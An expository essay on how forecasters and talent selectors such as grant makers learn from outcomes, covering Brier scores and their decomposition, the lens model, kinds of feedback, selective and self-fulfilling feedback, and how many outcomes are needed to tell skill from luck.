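# Learning to judge from outcomes: how forecasters and talent selectors improve, and how skill is told from luck

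## Predictions, outcomes and the kinds of feedback

Judgemental forecasting means using human judgement to estimate future events, with or without the help of statistics. Economists and intelligence analysts do it openly. Interviewers, scouts and grant makers also do it, because they choose people by guessing how well they will work later. Doubts about such guesses are old. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, cite a 1923 study of corn judges, whose predictions of relative yield correlated only 0.2 with the actual yield. People who want to improve are usually advised to write down their predictions and compare them with what happened. How much that helps depends on what they learn from the comparison and on how improvement is defined.

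Some forecasters give probabilities for dated events. On July 1, 2026, for example, a forecaster might give the probability that the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. When the Office for National Statistics publishes the figure on August 13, the question is resolved, meaning that anyone can look up the outcome. The example comes from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, but people answer such questions too, and a busy forecaster can collect hundreds of outcomes in a few years.

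A grant maker might interview twenty young researchers, rate each from 1 to 10 and fund five. The work that would show whether the ratings were right appears five or ten years later. Until then the grant maker has only proxy outcomes, which are earlier or substitute measures such as a first publication. The grant maker also gets only selective feedback, meaning outcomes for the people chosen, because nobody will see what the other fifteen would have done with the money. The common measure of a selector's skill is validity, the correlation between the ratings and the later performance of the people rated. But if a selector states a probability ("a 60% chance that this person does work we would fund again"), the same tools can be used for selectors and forecasters.

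### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. If only 55% happen, a forecaster who gave them 70% is overconfident. Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs among all similar cases.

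A person can be well calibrated but bad at telling cases apart, or the reverse. Stone and Opel borrow the example of a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of babies are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the predictions don't help distinguish boys from girls. Another doctor might say 100% for some babies and 0% for others, and be wrong fairly often. Those predictions are badly overconfident, but they still carry information if boys are much more common in the 100% group.

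### The Brier score

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so a single forecast *p* with outcome *o* scores (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster who says 75% scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters, people who had proved highly accurate in earlier tournaments, scored 0.086 after adjusting for question difficulty.

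Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both answers, yes and no, which doubles the score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses this doubled scale, so a correct 75% forecast scores 0.125 and the worst possible score is 2.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the real belief. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The unsquared gap lacks this property, as Kučinskas and colleagues point out. Someone who believes 70% has an expected gap of 0.42 when saying 70% but only 0.30 when saying 100%, so exaggerating improves the score.

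### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way of dividing the Brier score that researchers still use:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. It depends only on the questions, not on the forecaster. It is also the score of someone who states the base rate on every question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls such a person a base rate judge. The other two parts are found by grouping forecasts that state the same probability and calculating the share of events in each group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared distance between those shares and the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared distance between those shares and the stated probabilities. Larger groups count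 for more in both averages.

Suppose that Ann makes twenty forecasts, using only three probabilities, and that eight of the twenty events happen. The base rate is 40%.

| Ann says | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share | Forecasts × (share − base rate)² | Forecasts × (stated − share)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
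| Total | 20 | 8 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.20 |

Dividing the last two totals by twenty gives a discrimination of 0.06 and a calibration error of 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so Ann's Brier score is 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.19. Scoring her forecasts one by one gives the same score, since the squared gaps add up to 3.80 and 3.80 ÷ 20 = 0.19.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the parts as differences between scores, which is perhaps the easiest way to think of them. If Ann had stated the shares that came true (20%, 40% and 80%), she would have scored 0.18, which is 0.01 lower than her actual score. That 0.01 is her calibration error. If she had said 40% every time, she would have scored 0.24, and the 0.06 difference between that and 0.18 is her discrimination.

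Carl forecasts the same twenty events and says 40% every time. Exactly 40% of them happen, so his calibration is perfect, but his discrimination is zero and his score is 0.24. Suppose the events are the successes of the grant maker's twenty candidates, eight of whom would do well. Ann gives five candidates a 90% chance, and four of them do well. Carl rates all the candidates equally, so a grant maker who relied on his forecasts would have to choose five at random, and on average two would do well.

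A forecast that separates likely from unlikely outcomes can be more useful than a better-calibrated one that doesn't. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than the predicted 10%, but the forecasts are clearly more useful and have a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

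Calibration still matters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that a forecaster who separates yes from no well can get a good score and still be overconfident. Anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs that probability to be accurate. If a project is worth funding only when its chance of success exceeds 85%, Ann's forecast of 90% would lead someone to fund it even though her record of 80% falls below the threshold.

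Ann's twenty outcomes are too few to show that she is miscalibrated, though. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* shows that the standard split of the score overestimates calibration error in samples, because chance alone pushes the observed shares away from the stated probabilities. If each of five events really had a 90% chance, exactly four of them would happen about a third of the time.

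Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of forecasting rain. Where it rains on half of all days, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09, so a forecaster with no skill looks excellent. Differences in base rates can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues consider a set in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half concern rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who becomes perfect on the rare events but only matches the base rate on the other questions averages 0.125. One who only matches the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others does better, averaging about 0.10. So a grant maker who is very good at finding the one applicant in twenty who will do outstanding work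 might improve their Brier score only slightly.

The split has another weakness when the questions are about unrelated things, because it depends on "yes" meaning the same kind of event throughout, as it does in daily rain forecasts. The questions in the US intelligence tournament that Merkle and Hartman analysed ranged from elections to disease counts. If the organisers change "Will the minister resign?" to "Will the minister stay?", the base rate changes and the calibration and discrimination figures can change with it, but the Brier score does not. To correct for this, Merkle and Hartman recompute the split for many ways of matching up the answers and take the average.

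### Outcome, performance and task feedback

Outcome feedback means being told only what happened after a prediction. Performance feedback summarizes how someone's predictions compared with outcomes. Task feedback, which some papers call environmental feedback, is information about how the available signs actually relate to the outcome, for example that a high fever goes with pneumonia. The examples in the table are invented.

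| | The forecaster hears | The grant maker hears |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "The event you put at 35% happened." | "One of the people you funded in 2019 has left research." |
| Performance feedback | "Your 80% forecasts came true 65% of the time." | "Of the twelve people you rated 9 or 10, five did well." |
| Task feedback | "Governments that lose a budget vote fall within a year about half the time." | "Among past applicants, work samples predicted later results better than interviews did." |

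A forecaster who hears that their 80% forecasts came true 65% of the time learns to lower such numbers, but learns nothing about which of next month's events will happen. Stone and Opel therefore expected performance feedback to help calibration and task feedback to help discrimination. A single outcome could in principle help with both, but it is partly due to chance. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (2003), in *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting*, argue that people read patterns into the latest result, and that a summary over many results filters out some of the noise. However, a summary takes time to accumulate and may describe habits that the forecaster has already dropped.

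Studies label feedback differently. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, count a total score as part of outcome feedback, so their outcome feedback is partly performance feedback in the sense used here. Outside the laboratory, forecasters also tend to receive several kinds of feedback at once. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, studied 21 managers who forecast drug sales by adjusting the output of a statistical program. At one session at headquarters, the managers received accuracy figures, an explanation of the program, and statistics on their own habits of adjustment, which the literature calls cognitive process feedback. Because they received all three together, the effect of each cannot be separated.

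### What "improvement" can mean

Ann could improve her calibration by saying 80% where she used to say 90%, and making similar corrections to her other groups. On her twenty forecasts, that would lower her score from 0.19 to 0.18 at best. She could also improve her discrimination. If she learned to recognise the two events that happened despite her 10% forecasts, and moved them to her 90% group, her score would fall to 0.11. People also use "improvement" to mean a better overall score, but that score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination improved.

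An unchanged score can be just as uninformative. Merkle and Hartman note that if two forecasters have the same average Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination. Likewise, if a person's score and the base rate are the same before and after a course, any gain in calibration or discrimination has been offset by an equal loss in the other.

Transfer is improvement on kinds of questions that the person did not practise. A forecaster trained on elections may or may not do better on epidemics, and a grant maker who has learned to judge chemists may be no better with historians. An apparent gain in calibration may not transfer either, because someone who has merely learned to lower every confidence estimate will do better on questions where they were overconfident but worse on the rest. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 intelligence analysts on two types of question and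 found no relation between an analyst's gain on one type and their gain on the other.

### Why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group

Suppose Ann scores 0.19 in the spring, takes a course, and scores 0.15 in the autumn. She may have learned something, or the autumn questions may have been easier. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had seven AI models answer forty questions from each of three sources. Differences between questions accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.8% to 7.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, and people may differ more than these models did, but a change of questions could easily affect scores far more than a course does.

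Stone and Opel's experiment shows why a study of training needs a control group. They had 84 students judge which of two periods of art history each of 100 slides came from, then do the same with 100 different slides. In between, one group heard a lecture on art history and a control group did an unrelated task. On the easy slides, the lecture group's Brier score improved by 0.025, but the control group's improved by 0.022, so the lecture accounted for little of the gain. The controls' share of correct answers on those slides rose from 74.8% to 79.4% without any teaching. On the hard slides, the lecture group gained four times as much as the controls, so the lecture did help there.

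Researchers without a control group can allow for difficulty in other ways. Kelly and Mandel chose question sets that an earlier sample had answered with similar accuracy (69.15% and 68.60%). *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd forecast, which is the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people on the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, which allows a fairer comparison of forecasters who answered different questions. Legerstee and Franses, who say they had no control group, compared the managers' errors with those of the statistical program for the same products and months.

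These methods cannot rule out two other explanations for improvement. People get used to a task by doing it, and people who start with an unusually bad score tend to improve anyway, because part of the bad score was bad luck. Statisticians call this second effect regression to the mean, and it matters whenever an employer sends the worst performers on a course. Randomly assigning people to training or to a control group accounts for both explanations, since practice and luck then affect the two groups alike. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared their forecasting course with a control condition in this way over four years of tournaments.

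A grant maker's applicants play the same role as a forecaster's questions. If this year's funded researchers do better than those of five years ago, the interviewing may have improved, or the applicants may have been stronger. A useful comparison needs a second selector who has not had the training or feedback and who rates the same applicants in the same years.

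## When outcomes teach and when they mislead

Psychologists have mostly studied learning from outcomes with invented cases, because they can then control how hard the cases are. In a typical cue-learning task, a person sees several cues, such as a patient's temperature, pulse and white blood cell count. The person uses them to predict a number, such as the length of the patient's hospital stay, and then sees the true value. After a hundred or so cases, the experimenter can compare how the person uses the cues with how the cues actually relate to the outcome.

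### The lens model

The usual method for this comparison is the lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain how it works. Researchers fit two equations, each of which multiplies the cues by weights and adds up the results. The outcome equation predicts the true values from the cues. The judge equation predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. A formula that Tucker published in 1964 then splits the person's accuracy into parts:

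accuracy = *R*e × *G* × *R*s + *C* × √((1 − *R*e²)(1 − *R*s²))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes. For a selector, this is validity. |
| Predictability (*R*e) | The correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the outcome equation. It depends on the task and the cues, not on the person. |
| Matching (*G*) | The correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is 1 when the person's weights are in the same proportions as the true ones. |
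| Consistency (*R*s) | The correlation between the person's judgements and the predictions of the judge equation. It falls when the person rates identical cases differently. |
| *C* | The correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is above zero when the person uses something informative that the equations leave out, such as a cue that the researchers did not record. |

Suppose a grant maker rates applicants on a work sample, references and an interview. Predictability is 0.7, matching is 0.9, consistency is 0.8 and *C* is zero. The validity of the ratings is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50. With perfect weights it would rise to 0.56, and with perfect consistency to 0.63. With both it would reach 0.70, the most anyone could achieve by weighting and adding these cues. If the grant maker also noticed something useful that is not in the equations, so that *C* was 0.2, the last part of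 the formula would add about 0.09 to the original 0.50.

The same grant maker would look much worse in a less predictable field. If predictability were 0.3, validity would fall to 0.22, even with the same weights and consistency. A low validity can therefore come from the task, so it can be unfair to compare selectors in different fields by validity alone.

A formula that applied the grant maker's own weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.63, so it would predict better than the person it copies. Researchers call this bootstrapping. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Karelaia and Hogarth covered 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas that copied them averaged 0.64. Predictability, matching and consistency each averaged about 0.8. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008),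 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and comes to the same main conclusions.

These averages are rough. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier summaries did not properly correct for measurement error and other weaknesses in the studies. Most of the tasks were also done in laboratories, where the experimenters chose the cues. People who forecast elections or pick researchers probably have less informative cues.

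### Why outcomes alone teach slowly

People improve at cue-learning tasks. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, accuracy averaged 0.41 in the first block of trials and rose by 0.18 over about a hundred trials. The table gives the average gain for each kind of feedback. Cognitive process feedback was information about the weights people seemed to be using. Some tasks count in more than one row because the experimenters combined several kinds of feedback.

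| Feedback | Tasks | Accuracy at the start | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive process | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

People who start with low accuracy have more room to improve, so these gains are not directly comparable. After adjusting for the starting level and for features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive process feedback helped. Task feedback raised the product of matching and consistency by about 0.1 but had no significant effect on accuracy itself, so its advantage is less certain than summaries of this research tend to suggest. People can also improve without any feedback, simply by getting used to a task and answering more consistently, though the gain reported here comes from only ten tasks.

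An earlier review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989), *Effects of cognitive feedback on performance*, also concluded that people learn more from task feedback than from information about the weights they gave to cues. In 1973 Hammond, Summers and Deane found that people who received outcome feedback, meaning they saw the correct answers, performed worse than people who did not. In a three-cue task set by Hoffman and colleagues, combining the cues perfectly would have produced a correlation of 0.94, but the average participant reached 0.21 after 200 cases with outcome feedback.

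Berndt Brehmer, a psychologist who ran many such experiments, reviewed them in *In One Word: Not from Experience* (1980). He concluded that even a great deal of practice doesn't lead people to the best strategy, because they have no good way of thinking about chance. When a prediction fails, they look for a better rule, although the old one may have been the best available. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a similar explanation, that outcome feedback makes people switch hypotheses after each mistake. If the best possible rule is right 75% of the time, someone who drops a rule whenever it fails will keep the best one for only four cases on average.

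Telling people about chance does not seem to solve the problem. In four experiments with a single cue, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978, *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*) told participants that the relation between cue and outcome was probabilistic, but this did not lead them to use a better strategy. Task feedback is useful when it is more specific, such as how much weight each cue deserves. But someone has to work out those weights first, usually from many past cases, and a grant maker with twenty applicants a year may not have enough.

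Learning is probably harder still outside the laboratory. A participant in an experiment knows there is something to learn and which cues to look at. In ordinary life, according to Brehmer's account, as Einhorn and Hogarth summarise it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), people may not realise there is anything to learn, may not know what it is, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether they have learned it. Experience does not guarantee better judgement either. Experts in the 2007 meta-analysis applied their own rules more consistently than novices but were no more accurate, even after adjustment for the difficulty of their tasks.

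Outcomes still help in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, and they can help people find cues that nobody has pointed out to them. In *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, 36 college students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended on four to six cues. The experimenters had not told them about several of these cues, and the students used outcome feedback to find them. Most cue-learning experiments would miss this kind of learning because they give participants all the cues at the start. A forecaster may gain more from a surprising result by finding a new source of information than by adjusting the weight given to old ones.

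### Confidence that outlasts feedback

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, expected that people who studied solved examples would find chance patterns in them and become too confident, rather than learn how little they knew. In their first experiment, 52 people spent five minutes studying ten samples of handwriting, five by Europeans and five by Americans. Only some saw labels giving the right answers. All of them then classified ten new samples and gave the probability that each answer was right. Other experiments used ulcers, share prices, horse races and children's drawings.

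| Task | Correct after labelled examples | Average confidence | Correct after unlabelled examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Ulcers | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Share prices | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Horse races | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| Children's drawings | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy for the horse races, which had three runners, and 50% for the other tasks. Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen handwriting samples that they thought nobody could learn to classify, but participants learned to from ten examples. They also learned to diagnose the ulcers, which was easier because the researchers had picked cases whose signs pointed clearly to one diagnosis. In these two tasks, confidence roughly matched accuracy among people who had seen the labels, while those who had not were clearly overconfident about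 the handwriting. In the other three, people learned little or nothing. The researchers had predicted that the labels would cause overconfidence, but people in these three tasks were overconfident with or without them.

In another version of the drawings task, the instructions warned that the task might be impossible and invited people to answer 50% every time if they were completely unsure. Only 6 of 76 did so, and average confidence fell by about five percentage points. But only 40 of them saw the answers, and they studied them alongside the examples, so nobody made a prediction and then found out that it was wrong. Predicting first might have taught them more about their limits.

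Sieck and Arkes tested that possibility. Their participants played lawyers who had to guess whether potential jurors thought that terminally ill people should be allowed to end their lives. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey, and participants saw their age, political party, drinking, churchgoing and views on sex before marriage. In the first experiment, with 110 students in the final comparison, half learned the true answer after each of 120 cases. Everyone then judged 60 more cases without feedback. Among students who had no other help, the earlier feedback made almost no difference to accuracy or confidence. Those who had received it got 62% right with an average confidence of 75%, and those who had not got 61% right with an average confidence of 76%.

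Other students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right for 74% of these jurors. Those who had received feedback clicked it in only 30% of cases. When asked afterwards how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation, they said about half the time, overestimating by 24 percentage points. Students without feedback overestimated by 37 points. Feedback may therefore have made students somewhat more modest in hindsight, but it did not lower the confidence they stated for each case, when lower confidence could have led them to use the equation.

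In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart with their average confidence next to their percentage of correct answers, but this feedback did not reduce overconfidence. In a third experiment, participants also had to recall both numbers from memory, say whether their confidence was too high or too low, and enter how much they should adjust it. They later looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% in the control group, and got 68% right, compared with 64%. Their overconfidence was 6 points, compared with 10 in the control group. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the gap narrowed because people followed the equation more and became more accurate. When Sieck and Arkes tested the exercise without the equation, it lowered confidence only slightly, by about 3.5 points. Longer programmes of calibration training can have a larger effect.

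### Outcomes that a selector never sees

Unlike laboratory participants, selectors usually don't see the answer to every case. Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), asked why people trust their judgement so much when research finds it poor. They proposed that confidence grows with the number and importance of the successes and failures people notice. People also find it hard to look for evidence that would prove them wrong, and selectors often can't see that evidence in their work.

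A grant maker's success rate is informative about skill only when compared with how the other applicants would have done. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would do well if they were funded. A grant maker who picks 20 at random will, on average, see 16 of them do well. The 64 rejected applicants who would also have done well go unnoticed, so each success seems to confirm the grant maker's judgement. In a harder field, where only 10% of applicants would do well, a skilled grant maker might double that rate and still see 80% of the grants fail.

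The correlation between ratings and results can also mislead. If the grant maker funds only people rated 9 or 10, their ratings hardly differ, so the correlation between rating and later success will usually be lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Selective feedback can therefore make the grant maker's judgment look worse than it is, as well as better.

Getting feedback only on accepted candidates can also distort how strict a selector is. In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) studied how decision makers can become biased when they get feedback only after saying yes, as in college admissions. A college that admits a weak student sees the mistake, but one that rejects a strong student usually does not. If it raises its standards after each mistake it sees, it may not notice when they become too high.

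Failed companies disappear, and fund managers close funds that do badly, so anyone who studies only the survivors will overestimate the chance of success. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) reports strong evidence from an investment game that people neglect this kind of selection when they learn from other people's outcomes.

### Choices that change the outcome

Even complete information about the rejected applicants would not always be enough, because a choice can affect the outcome. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue, and the predictions always came true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

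Selectors can make their own predictions come true in less harmful ways. A company may give its favourite recruits the best mentors, and a grant gives a researcher time and equipment. Suppose a grant raises anyone's chance of doing good work from 50% to 70%, and the grant maker again picks at. random. A grant maker who follows up every applicant will find that 70% of the funded ones and 50% of the rejected ones did well. The difference looks like good judgement but comes entirely from the money. To separate the effect of judgement from that of money, the grant maker can fund a few low-rated applicants and give them the same support as the rest. If the high-rated applicants do no better, the ratings probably did little to predict who would do well.

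Forecasters of public events mostly avoid both problems. The result of an election becomes known whatever a forecaster predicted, and one person's forecast rarely changes it. That makes forecasters' records easier to interpret than selectors' records, although chance still affects every outcome.

### When one bad result ends the sampling

A selector's first few results also affect what they see later. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called one form of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. People keep trying options that seem good and avoid those that seem bad, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

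Suppose 100 grant makers each fund one person from a field they do not know, where 60% of applicants succeed. On average, 40 of them see a failure and never fund that field again, so their records stay at a 0% success rate. The other 60 see a success and keep funding the field, and their records fall from 100% towards 60%. In the end, the 100 grant makers estimate the success rate at 36% on average, far below the true 60%, although each of them has remembered every result correctly.

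The wrong belief persists because the people who hold it have stopped gathering the experience that could correct it. Denrell and March offered this effect as another explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to fear of risk or resistance to change. Denrell later extended the argument to people who choose a disappointing option less often without giving it up completely. A grant maker who funds fewer historians after a bad year will still learn about historians, but more slowly than about everyone else. Deliberately funding someone from a neglected group now and then would supply the missing evidence, though some of those grants would look unwise at the time.

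### Can anyone tell in advance when experience will help?

Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, tried to agree on when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they named two conditions. The environment must contain cues with a stable relation to the outcome, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They did not think an expert's confidence shows whether these conditions hold. In terms of the lens model, predictability must be high enough, and the expert must have had a chance to improve the matching.

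Hogarth and colleagues instead compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they have learned. A learning environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. An environment is wicked if results for rejected applicants are missing, if those selected get special treatment, or if the applicants change without the selector noticing, for example when a local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying. In the last kind of wicked environment, people have learned to rely on something unrelated to the outcome, such as a candidate's looks.

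A kind environment can still be very hard to predict. Someone who forecasts share prices and checks every result gets complete and accurate feedback, so this environment could be kind, but it would fail Kahneman and Klein's first condition if the available cues contained almost no information. Hogarth and colleagues note that people may predict less well in a noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. The distinction matters for keeping score because more outcomes gradually average out random error but do not remove a systematic difference.

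Both sets of labels can become circular, because a critic can always explain an expert's poor results afterwards by saying that the environment was wicked or the cues were too weak. Some features are easy to check beforehand, though, such as whether results will arrive for rejected applicants, how long they will take and whether selection brings extra support. Others are harder to check, since a selector who hasn't noticed that the applicants have changed can't use that change to classify the environment. Predictability is also difficult to establish, because a statistical model that finds no useful cues may have left out the ones that experts use. Kindness has no agreed scale. Hogarth and colleagues say that it varies by degree but only sort environments into types, so their scheme can't be used to estimate how much worse judgement will be in one wicked environment than in another.

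There is some evidence that the labels can predict how well people will judge. Hogarth and Soyer deliberately created kind environments by letting people watch a random process produce many outcomes before they answered questions about probability. People usually get these questions wrong, but Hogarth and colleagues report that their answers were quite accurate after this simulated experience. This supports the claim that better feedback improves judgement, but only for problems where a computer can generate unlimited outcomes, which it can't do for the careers of twenty researchers.

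The lens model studies provide a rough test of Kahneman and Klein's first condition. More predictable tasks lead to higher accuracy almost by definition, since predictability is a term in the formula. If stable cues also help people learn, people should use the cues better in predictable tasks. Across all the tasks Karelaia and Hogarth collected, predictability was almost uncorrelated with matching (−0.01) and consistency (0.08). In the 45 field studies with the necessary data, it was correlated with consistency (0.52), but its correlation with matching (0.22) was not statistically significant. In those studies, people in more predictable settings applied their rules more consistently, but there was no clear sign that they had found better rules.

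## How many outcomes it takes to tell skill from luck

Even with complete and accurate feedback, a good forecaster can have a bad year by chance, and a grant maker who picks at random can do well. A longer record reduces the influence of luck, but only slowly.

### Comparing two forecasters

In a tournament where every question was as uncertain as a coin toss, a perfect forecaster would say 50% each time and always score 0.25. Suppose a worse forecaster is always off by ten percentage points, saying 40% on some questions and 60% on others. Each forecast scores 0.16 if it leans the right way and 0.36 if it leans the wrong way, for an average of 0.26. The error therefore worsens the average score by only 0.01, while luck moves the score on each question up or down by 0.1.

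MacKay uses these figures to show how many questions it takes for skill to show. The standard deviation of luck, which is the usual size of its swings, shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, from 0.1 on one question to 0.01 over 100 and 0.005 over 400. The worse forecaster still beats the perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), luck gives the gap between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N* over *N* questions. For two people who typically differ by 0.1, the limit is 0.01 over 100 questions. A gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, would be good evidence that one of them is better.

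MacKay applied this rule to a contest in which members of the University of York's mathematics department forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. A forecaster who always gave a win, a draw and a loss a one-third chance each would have scored 0.333. MacKay won with 0.298, but beat the head of department, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, by only 0.002. MacKay thought the win was probably luck. Under the rule, the ranks of the top 15 to 20 forecasters were uncertain by about three to five places either way.

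A margin of 0.02 is also more than most forecasters can expect to win by. The perfect forecaster's expected lead over the worse one is only 0.01, so 100 questions will usually fail to separate them. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. By that standard, the comparison needs about 785 questions. If the worse forecaster were off by twenty points instead of ten, the expected lead would be four times as large but the variation due to luck would only double, so about 200 questions would be enough.

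Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) made a similar calculation in *Foresight Arena* for AI agents that compete with a prediction market, where traders' bets set a probability. An agent's score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market says 60% and the agent says 80%, the agent gains 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it does not. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting 0.01 takes about four times as many.

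Simulations with a wider range of probabilities give similar results. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. When a reader asked whether a difference that can't be detected with 100 questions matters, the author replied that being consistently off by ten points does. An error of that size would clearly matter to someone making many decisions from those forecasts.

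*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows the same problem with real questions. It used 202 tournament questions to test whether AI models forecast better after deliberating with one another. Average error (on a logarithmic scale) fell by 0.020 when different models shared the same information and by 0.022 when each had different information, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. The change in error varied twice as much from question to question in the second case, so the improvement there had to be about 0.047 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

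Someone who has to hire one of two forecasters can't wait for 785 questions, though, and a shorter test still helps. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions, in which a forecaster with a typical error of 5 points beat one with a typical error of 10 points 77% of the time. An employer who hired the winner would therefore choose the worse forecaster almost a quarter of the time.

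### Counting a selector's successes

A selector's record is often even less informative because it lists only hits and misses. Aldous calls counting correct yes-or-no predictions "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters, but a selector who hasn't stated probabilities can be judged on little else.

A formula for factory inspectors, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from a US government handbook of engineering statistics, also works for hit rates. Call the field average *p*₀ and the selector's true hit rate *p*₁. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the number of picks needed is

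*N* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a selector with a true hit rate of 30% in a field that averages 20%, the numerator is 0.784 + 0.386 = 1.17. Dividing by 0.1, the difference between the two rates, and squaring the result gives about 137 picks. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the difference.

| Field average | Selector's true hit rate | Picks needed | Years at five picks a year |
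|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 36 | 7 |
| 20% | 30% | 137 | 27 |
| 20% | 25% | 528 | 106 |
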